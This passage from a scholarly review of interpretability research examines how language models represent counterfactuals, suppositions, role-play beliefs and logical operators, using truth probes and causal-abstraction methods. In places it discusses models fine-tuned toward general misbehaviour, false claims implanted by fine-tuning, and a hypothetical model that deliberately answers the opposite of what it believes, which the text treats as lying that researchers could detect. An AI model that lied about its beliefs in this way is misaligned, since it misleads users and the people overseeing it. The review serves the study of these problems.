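Such a tag would be useful for counterfactuals, but it can't be the meaning of "would have", because it also applies to descriptions of paintings and of yesterday. Probes did find some finer structure, with related settings such as "if things were different" and "possibly" resembling each other more closely. The text also states the hypothetical colour, and "if things were different" doesn't mention any change that would make the cup green, so the model can only look the colour up. In a harder version, a 14-billion-parameter model had to select the colour according to which of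 several conditions held. The directions for selected colours overlapped with those for stated ones, but choosing between the branches of a text is still easier than working out a consequence that the text doesn't give.

Steele and colleagues found a similar gap in larger models between looking things up and working them out. GPT-4.1 and several other models kept the stated colours of eight objects apart without error. When the models had to derive the colours in a painting from a rule, the strongest got between 90 and 100 per cent right, but Llama-8B got only 31 per cent. Models could also read off what someone "would believe" if the lights were on. They did much worse with "might believe", which they often treated as a report of what the person actually believes.

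### Supposing, pretending and believing

To evaluate "If Lyon were in Spain, its road signs would be in Spanish", a model has to suppose that Lyon is in Spain without treating that as true. The truth direction might show this distinction, but only if it tracks what is true in the actual world rather than what the text says.

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested how truth directions respond to premises. Some of their prompts describe a picture the model can't see. In one, the premise is that "Four children are playing in some water" is a correct description, or an incorrect one, and the conclusion is that the children are wet. Other prompts use school science. For example, the premise is that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and the conclusion is that its shortest days are in December.

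Premises had a large effect, even on probes that the researchers had fitted to statements without premises. In Llama-2-7B, a mean-difference probe gave science conclusions an average probability of 0.49 on their own, 0.71 after premises that supported them, and 0.31 after premises that contradicted them. But for many of the probes fitted without premises, an unrelated sentence or a string of random characters moved the result about as much as a relevant premise did. So a change along the truth direction after "Suppose that Lyon is in Spain" might have nothing to do with the supposition.

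Schouten and colleagues also intervened on the premises. When they shifted a premise's activation towards "false" in Llama-2-13B, the probe's probability for a conclusion that the premise supported fell by up to about ten percentage points, and its probability for a conclusion that the premise contradicted rose. A premise's position along the truth direction therefore affects the conclusion's position, which is the kind of link that reasoning from a supposition would need. However, they measured the effect with the same direction rather than with the model's answers, and their prompts presented the premises as correct or incorrect, not as suppositions.

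Role-play is closer to supposition, because a model can speak for a character without agreeing with them. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) made Llama-3.3-70B play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted that "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". They compared several ways of changing the model and put the truth probe's output on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. They also checked whether the model defended a claim when somebody challenged it, and whether it reasoned from the claim later:

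| What the researchers trained the model on | Rise in truth score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| A character's values and descriptions of itself | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Data that makes a model misbehave in general | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row concerns different claims, such as denials of historical atrocities. In the first row, the model played the part convincingly, but its truth scores barely changed and it usually gave up the claim, which is consistent with pretending. The second row is harder to interpret because the model acted much as if it believed the claims, but its truth scores rose only a little.

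The character's opinions did have some effect on scores along the truth direction. False statements that the character would have accepted scored higher during role-play, relative to their scores before the role-play, than false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. So even in role-play, the direction reflects something besides what is actually true.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) reports a larger effect. It implanted false claims in models by prompting or fine-tuning, and found that ordinary truth probes then classified these claims much like known truths. Probes designed to be more robust could still distinguish most of the implanted claims from true ones. The two studies' prompting results may differ because Sturgeon and colleagues' prompts described a character without asserting each of the character's beliefs. Asserting a claim may move the truth direction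 more than describing someone who would accept it.

The difference between supposing and believing may not be visible at the words that express the content. Steele and Wen (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, found no tag at the word for the cup's colour that marked it as the real colour or only the one Anna believed it to be. Instead, a state at the question separated the two by determining which colour the model retrieved. If suppositions work the same way, a probe on "Lyon is in Spain" could give the same result whether the text presents it as a supposition or an assertion.

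The phrasebook test would work better here because it tests how the model uses the content. After "Suppose that Lyon is in Spain", a model should answer that the imagined road signs are in Spanish, but still recommend a French phrasebook for a real trip. Researchers could look for a state that differs between supposing this and believing it, and copy it from the supposition into the belief. If the state marks suppositions, copying it should change the phrasebook advice but not the answer about the imagined signs.

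### Learning to carry over what is particular to a case

Real counterfactual reasoning has to keep some facts about the actual case while changing others. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, built a task in which this can be measured exactly. Each example consists of two numbers that satisfy

y = βx + u

where β is the same for all examples in a prompt and u is a disturbance peculiar to each one. The network receives a list of pairs (x, y), a marker that picks out one of them, and a new value x*. It has to output what y would have been in that example if x had been x*.

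Suppose β is 2 and the pairs are (1, 5), (2, 4) and (3, 9). To find what y would have been in the first example if x had been 2, we first infer the disturbance from what happened, which gives u = 5 − 2×1 = 3. We then replace x with 2 and recompute y with the same disturbance, which gives 2×2 + 3 = 7. This differs from the y of 4 in the second pair, where x was actually 2, and from the best prediction for a new example with x = 2, which is 6 because the average disturbance in the list is 2.

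Miller and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer and three kinds of recurrent network from scratch on this task. With enough examples in the prompt, the transformer's predictions were nearly optimal, and two of the recurrent networks did about as well. Transformers also did well on versions in which the relation between x and y was curved or the disturbance was multiplied instead of added. In a further experiment with simulated populations of predators and prey, the networks had to recompute a whole history from a different starting point with the same random disturbances.

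To locate the ability, the researchers removed either the attention modules or the MLPs before training. Transformers with only attention learned the task, and those with only MLPs learned nothing. Eight attention heads also worked better spread over several layers than all in one. Much of this was to be expected, since a network made only of MLPs has no access to the earlier pairs and would fail at any task that depends on them.

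Nor did anyone find a state for u. The right answer can be written as

y* = y + β(x* − x)

which doesn't mention u, so a network could compute it without ever representing the disturbance. And since every prompt asked for a counterfactual value, these networks never had to distinguish what happened from what would have happened.

### Changing the wiring

A decisive test would give a model a small world, change the causal structure that the model represents, and check that only the counterfactual answers change. Suppose a text says that the mains is on and powers a lamp, that a relay switches on a charged battery whenever the mains is off, and that the battery is wired to the lamp. A second text is the same except that the battery is wired to a bell. In both, the lamp is lit and the bell is silent. The researcher finds the state that seems to represent the battery's wiring, copies it from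 the run on the second text into the run on the first, and asks:

| Question | Before copying | After copying |
|---|---|---|
| Is the lamp lit? | yes | yes |
| Is the bell ringing? | no | no |
| If the mains had been off, would the lamp have been lit? | yes | no |
| If the mains had been off, would the bell have rung? | no | yes |
| If the mains had been off and the battery flat, would the bell have rung? | no | no |
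| If the mains isn't what is powering the lamp, is something else powering it? | yes | yes |

The third and fourth questions together control for a bias towards "yes" or "no". The fifth shows that the copied state hasn't simply linked the bell with "yes". The last question is another version of the indicative one about Oswald. The lamp is certainly lit, so something must be powering it, however the battery is wired.

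The researcher should not choose the state just because it changes the model's answers about the wiring. In one of Steele and colleagues' experiments, a rule assigned blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, one set of directions completely changed the reported colour but never changed the recipient. A different set changed the recipient every time. A state could likewise make a model answer that the battery is wired to the bell without affecting its answer about what would have happened.

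A model could also pass by treating "if the mains had been off" as the start of a new story. To rule this out, the researcher can use Miller and colleagues' idea of a disturbance that carries over. Suppose the lamp flickers in both texts. In one, the mains current is unsteady, and in the other, the current is steady but the bulb is loose. On battery power, the lamp would not have flickered in the first case but still would have in the second. Copying the state for the cause of the flicker from the second run into the first should therefore leave the answer to "Is the lamp flickering?" at "yes" and change the answer to "Would it have flickered on the battery?" from "no" to "yes". A model that started a new story would have no basis for predicting a flicker.

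Passing these tests would show that the model works out counterfactual answers from a representation of causes, but not that it has a state for "would have". The Oswald pair can help to test for such a state. The researcher could look for what differs inside the model between "If the mains didn't power the lamp, did something else?" and "If the mains hadn't powered the lamp, would something else have?", then copy that difference into the model's internal state while it answers a question about a dam that broke in a storm. "If the storm didn't break the dam, did something else?" should normally get the answer "yes", because the dam did break. After copying, the answer should be "no", unless the story says that engineers were about to blow up the dam anyway.

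## Could a different interpretation fit the same internal states equally well?

Even if a model passed every test proposed so far for "not", "or" or "would have", a different interpretation of its internal states might predict the same behaviour. Each test compares the model's behaviour with the predictions of one interpretation. Philosophers first studied this problem in people.

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist trying to translate an unknown language. The speakers say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past, so the linguist writes "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also attached parts of one, so "attached rabbit parts" would fit the evidence too if the linguist also changed the translations of words like "same" and "one". Quine was more optimistic about identifying some operators. On his test, a word means "not" if adding it turns sentences that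 speakers accept into sentences they reject, and vice versa. A connective means "and" if speakers accept the compound exactly when they accept both parts, and "or" if they reject it exactly when they reject both. He didn't think such a test could identify "every" and "some", since their translation depends on what counts as one thing.

Donald Davidson added that people accept a sentence partly because of what it means to them and partly because of what they believe. If someone says "The key is in the chest" when it is in the drawer, they may have a false belief, or they may use "chest" to mean the drawer. Davidson advised choosing the interpretation that makes the speaker most reasonable, but he acknowledged that several might do equally well.

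A 2026 conference paper, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, uses this argument against Chalmers's thought log. If incompatible sets of beliefs and desires make equally good sense of an AI system, there may be no unique log to recover, and the log's contents will depend on the interpreter's choices. The paper concludes that we must either stop defining attitudes by the best interpretation or find constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation. Unlike Quine's linguist, interpretability researchers can inspect and change the internal states of the system they are interpreting, which gives them an advantage.

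### From network states to the variables of an algorithm

The theory behind interchange interventions is called causal abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, use it as a common language for many interpretability methods, including activation patching, sparse autoencoders and steering. Let N be a network and A an algorithm. One function, τ, translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables. Another, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

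τ(Run(Nᵢ)) = Run(A_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers, where Nᵢ is the network after the intervention. In other words, we get the same values whether we intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm.

An algorithm's variables rarely correspond to single neurons, so researchers first redescribe an activation h with an invertible function φ, called an alignment map. To intervene, they compute φ(h), replace the entries they think represent a variable with the same entries from another run, and convert the result back with φ⁻¹. Distributed alignment search trains φ until the network's outputs after such replacements match the algorithm's. A rotation was enough for φ in the earlier task with two pairs of objects.

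In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues propose that a physical system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is an abstraction of it in this sense. They are responding to Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who argued that a rock or a wall would implement nearly every program under naive theories, which accept almost any mapping from physical to computational states. Requiring the mapping to preserve the effects of interventions seems to rule this out, but whether it does depends on which maps φ we allow.

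### Almost any network, almost any algorithm

If we allow every invertible φ, the definition becomes trivial, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
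- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Every algorithm for the task is therefore an abstraction of the network, as long as the interventions only use values that some input could produce. The proof works because φ can act as a lookup table that carries out the algorithm's computation itself. Each input has its own activation, so φ can map that activation to the value the algorithm's variable would have for that input. When a researcher replaces this value, φ⁻¹ can return an activation that leads to the output the algorithm requires.

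This matters for operators because different combinations of them can have the same truth table. For instance, "p or q" is equivalent to "not (not p and not q)". Under these assumptions, a network that correctly answers questions about "or" implements both an algorithm with a single "or" step and one that uses "not" three times and "and" once.

Sutter and colleagues also tried to find such maps in practice. In a small network trained on the task with two pairs, linear maps fitted the third layer much worse than the earlier layers. More flexible maps, themselves neural networks, fitted almost perfectly in every layer. The most flexible ones even made networks with random weights behave as the algorithm predicts more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

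Another experiment used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. After a text like "Ann and Greg found a mango. Greg gave it to", the right continuation is "Ann". The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names occur. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but flexible maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size. The maps reached 100 per cent accuracy in models with random weights. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover the random models or those that failed to learn the task.

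However, the theorem shows only that a map exists, not that anyone can find it. In the task with two pairs, even the flexible maps stayed at around 50 per cent for one algorithm that copies the first object into a variable. Sutter and colleagues think these maps were still not flexible enough.

### How "and" becomes "or"

With operators, we can get a rival interpretation without a complicated map, just by swapping the labels "true" and "false". Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, describe an electronic gate whose voltages are either low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or high (1.0 to 1.5 volts):

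| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means "true" | If low means "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| low | high | low | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| high | low | low | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| high | high | high | true, true → true | false, false → false |

The fourth column is the truth table for "and", and the last is the truth table for "or". Nothing inside the gate favours either. If we swap the labels throughout a larger circuit, its other operations change too (treating quantifiers as operations on the truth values for individual objects, and modals as operations on the truth values in individual worlds):

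| With the original labels | With the labels swapped |
|---|---|
| not | not |
| and | or |
| exactly one of p, q | both or neither |
| if p, then q | q and not p |
| every | some |
| most | at least half |
| must | might |

If the labels "true" and "false" are swapped, "and" becomes "or" and "or" becomes "and", but "not" stays the same. This is why a probe that relies on consistency under negation can't be used to determine which of its two labels means "true".

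Swapping the labels need not make the gate wrong about everything, because we can also change which statements the inputs are about. Suppose input 1 is high exactly when the key is in the chest, and input 2 is high exactly when the lamp is lit. If we swap only the labels, input 1 marks "The key is in the chest" as false whenever the key is there. So we also let input 1 stand for "The key is not in the chest" and input 2 for "The lamp is not lit". A high output then marks "The key is not in the chest or the lamp is not lit" as false. That statement is false exactly when "The key is in the chest and the lamp is lit" is true. The two interpretations therefore agree about which situation each voltage indicates, but differ on whether a high output marks the statement with "and" as true or the one with "or" as false.

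To choose between these interpretations, we have to look outside the gate. Frances Egan's *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* discusses Shagrir's example of a system that connects two sensors to a mechanical arm. We would call the system an "or" gate if the arm moves when either sensor is stimulated, and an "and" gate if it moves only when both are. A language model's surroundings are mainly the text it receives and produces, along with any tools it can use. Whether these are enough to determine how we should label its internal states depends on what else we require of an interpretation.

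### Are simple maps enough?

The obvious response to the triviality result is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. This restriction excludes the lookup tables, and it isn't arbitrary, because later layers can easily use information that a linear function can read. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a simple map can still make a model look as if it uses a rule that it doesn't use.

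Suppose activations have two entries (g, n), where g is −1 if the subject of the sentence is a man and 1 if it is a woman, and n is negative for singular and positive for plural. The model uses only n to choose between "is" and "are". "The man next to the counter" gives (−1, −1) and "The woman next to the counter" gives (1, −1), so the model continues both with "is". Now choose the linear map

φ(g, n) = (g, n − 2g)

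which turns the man's activation into (−1, 1) and the woman's into (1, −3). If we copy the woman's first entry into the man's run, we get (1, 1). Converting back gives g = 1 and n = 1 + 2×1 = 3, so the model now writes "are". Copying the man's first entry into the woman's run gives n = −5, and the model still writes "is". The model therefore appears to follow the rule that women take plural verbs, although g has no effect on its verbs at all. Only φ connects the two.

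Sutter and colleagues found a map that did this for the same absurd rule in a Pythia model with a billion parameters. They found another in Llama-3.1-8B for carrying the one in addition. With this map, copying the supposed state for "nothing to carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 usually changed the answer from 91 to 81, as expected. But erasing the two dimensions the map had identified lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, so the model probably doesn't need them to carry. This is strong evidence but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for erased parts. The maps combined a rotation with a linear step in two dimensions. Sutter and colleagues also prove that rotations alone can produce the same illusion, under stricter conditions.

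This problem affects operators as much as nouns and verbs. A map could imitate a circuit for "or" by linking a direction that detects the word "or" to one that makes the model say "yes". Steele and colleagues used a similar search to find their directions for hypothetical colours. Researchers could check those directions by erasing them and seeing whether the model still answers ordinary questions about the colours correctly.

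Simplicity can't rule out the swapped labels either, because swapping them only requires multiplying φ by −1, and if φ is linear, so is −φ. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also requires that its linear maps not lengthen any vector, but multiplying by −1 leaves lengths unchanged. So a preference for simple maps helps rule out lookup tables for both names and operators, but it doesn't help us choose between "and" and "or".

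### Do interpretations have to work on new inputs?

A lookup table covers only the inputs used to build it. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps from the mango task failed on names that had not occurred in training. In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues argue that a good explanation should predict what a system will do in cases nobody has tried. For example, if a child really compares two relations when looking at pairs of shapes and faces, the same ability should extend to pairs of arrows. Geiger and colleagues also cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how well models would do on variants of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira.

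This constraint is especially useful for operators, because "and" can join any two statements, while "Paris" stands for one city. A lookup table fitted on statements about keys and lamps would be very unlikely to work for ones about whales and prime numbers.

The maps for verbs and addition worked on new prompts of the same kind because the directions they linked exist for all such prompts. Testing a supposed state therefore requires different tasks, not just more examples. New inputs can't distinguish two interpretations of a circuit that differ only in consistently swapped labels, because both make the same predictions for every input.

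### Links to the world and to what the model says

We can swap "Paris" and "Rome" throughout an interpretation, just as we can swap "true" and "false". But then the state we interpret as "Rome" would mostly come from text that people wrote about Paris, which is a good reason to reject the swap. *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, another paper from the 2026 conference, objects to this argument on the grounds that language models have almost no direct contact with the world, so their states might represent only what people write about Paris, rather than the city. A theory of what these states represent would have to show that a connection through human texts is enough for them to represent the city.

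We can use the world only indirectly to interpret operators, since nothing in it causes "and". If we already know which states mark "The key is in the chest" and "The lamp is lit" as true, we can work out the truth table of a circuit that combines them. Knowing that a state occurs when the key is in the chest isn't enough, because the state may mark "The key is in the chest" as true or "The key is not in the chest" as false.

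If a state usually leads the model to write a sentence in its own voice, we can count that state as the model's acceptance of the sentence. This applies Quine's test of assent to the model's internal states. It helps more with "and" and "or" than with names, because we can test a connective by knowing only which sentences the model accepts, not what they are about.

But Quine's test depends on the model being sincere. Suppose a model consistently answers the opposite of what it takes to be true. It answers "yes" to "The key is in the chest and the lamp is lit" whenever it takes at least one part to be false. These are exactly the cases in which it answers "yes" to at least one part on its own, so by Quine's test its "and" means "or".

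A better explanation is that the model understands "and" but is lying. Researchers could test this by giving the model a task, such as fetching the key, and seeing whether it goes to the chest after denying that the key is there. This is Davidson's problem again, since we can't tell what the model means without also deciding what it believes. For "every" and "some", even honest answers may not settle what the model means, if Quine was right that translating these words depends on how we divide the world into things.

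### What the system is for

What people use a system for might also help determine what its parts mean. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, also from the 2026 conference, says that a system has a "deployment function" if people design, deploy or use it to do something. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its developers trained it only to predict text. A component's function depends on how it contributes to the system's function. The paper compares this with Roman concrete, which resists seawater because minerals in it form tiny plates. On this view, forming the plates was the minerals' function even though the Romans didn't know about them.

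Goldstein and Levinstein appealed to training history instead. The conference paper replies that interpretability researchers mostly want to explain how a model performs its present tasks and why it fails at them. Deployment functions also allow for mistakes, because a component may fail to carry the information it should.

This helps with the earlier puzzle about a model that treats "not every" as "none". If people use the model to answer questions in ordinary English, the component fails to do what correct answers require, so the model is getting "not every" wrong rather than using a different operator correctly. Deployment can also favour interpreting the representation of "Paris" as the city rather than the word, since most users ask about the city.

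Deployment doesn't obviously settle whether the original or the swapped labels are correct, though. The same contribution to correct answers could be described as a circuit applying "and" to marks of truth or applying "or" to marks of falsehood. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf, in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, appeal to functions that extend further beyond the system, which might favour one description if the circuit's output controlled something like the mechanical arm. It would also be strange if meanings changed with every new use. If someone deployed the same chatbot to spread false rumours, its circuit for "and" would contribute to a different goal, but that hardly seems a reason to say it now stands for something else.

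### Are interpretations just tools?

Some philosophers don't think an interpretation has to be uniquely correct. Daniel Dennett recommended treating a system as a rational agent whenever doing so predicts its behaviour. On a related view, interpretivism, a system believes something if attributing that belief to it makes sense of what it does. On Egan's deflationary view, content is a "gloss" on a computation rather than part of what defines it. In interpretability, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour, a single circuit had several interpretations, and several algorithms fitted the same network. It mentions that researchers could ask only that explanations predict a system's behaviour or help people control it.

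Control over outputs is too low a standard on its own, because the maps for verbs and addition let researchers control outputs through directions that the model doesn't seem to use for the task. Someone who regards interpretations as tools can require them to predict more, including what happens when researchers erase those directions.

In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita raises the realist objection that an interpretation can account for behaviour and still be inaccurate. We can explain a robot vacuum cleaner's behaviour by saying it wants to find dust, but that doesn't mean it has desires. Chalmers tries to avoid this objection by speaking of "quasi-beliefs", which play some of the roles of beliefs without requiring a mind. DeVita thinks such explanations lack substance, since they could miss internal states that differ from anything in human psychology.

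The disagreement matters less for some rival interpretations than for others. When it has to fetch the key, a model that lies will act differently from one that uses "and" to mean "or". The two labellings of the gate are more like Celsius and Fahrenheit, a comparison Davidson used for rival interpretations. They agree about every input, output and intervention, and a realist can accept that they describe the same facts. DeVita suggests describing a model's states by sets of possible worlds, and in those terms the two labellings are the same. A thought log would still have to use one of them. It could record that the model accepts "The key is in the chest and the lamp is lit", or that it rejects "The key is not in the chest or the lamp is not lit". A reader could use either log to find the key, but would reach different conclusions from them about whether the model has a state for "and".
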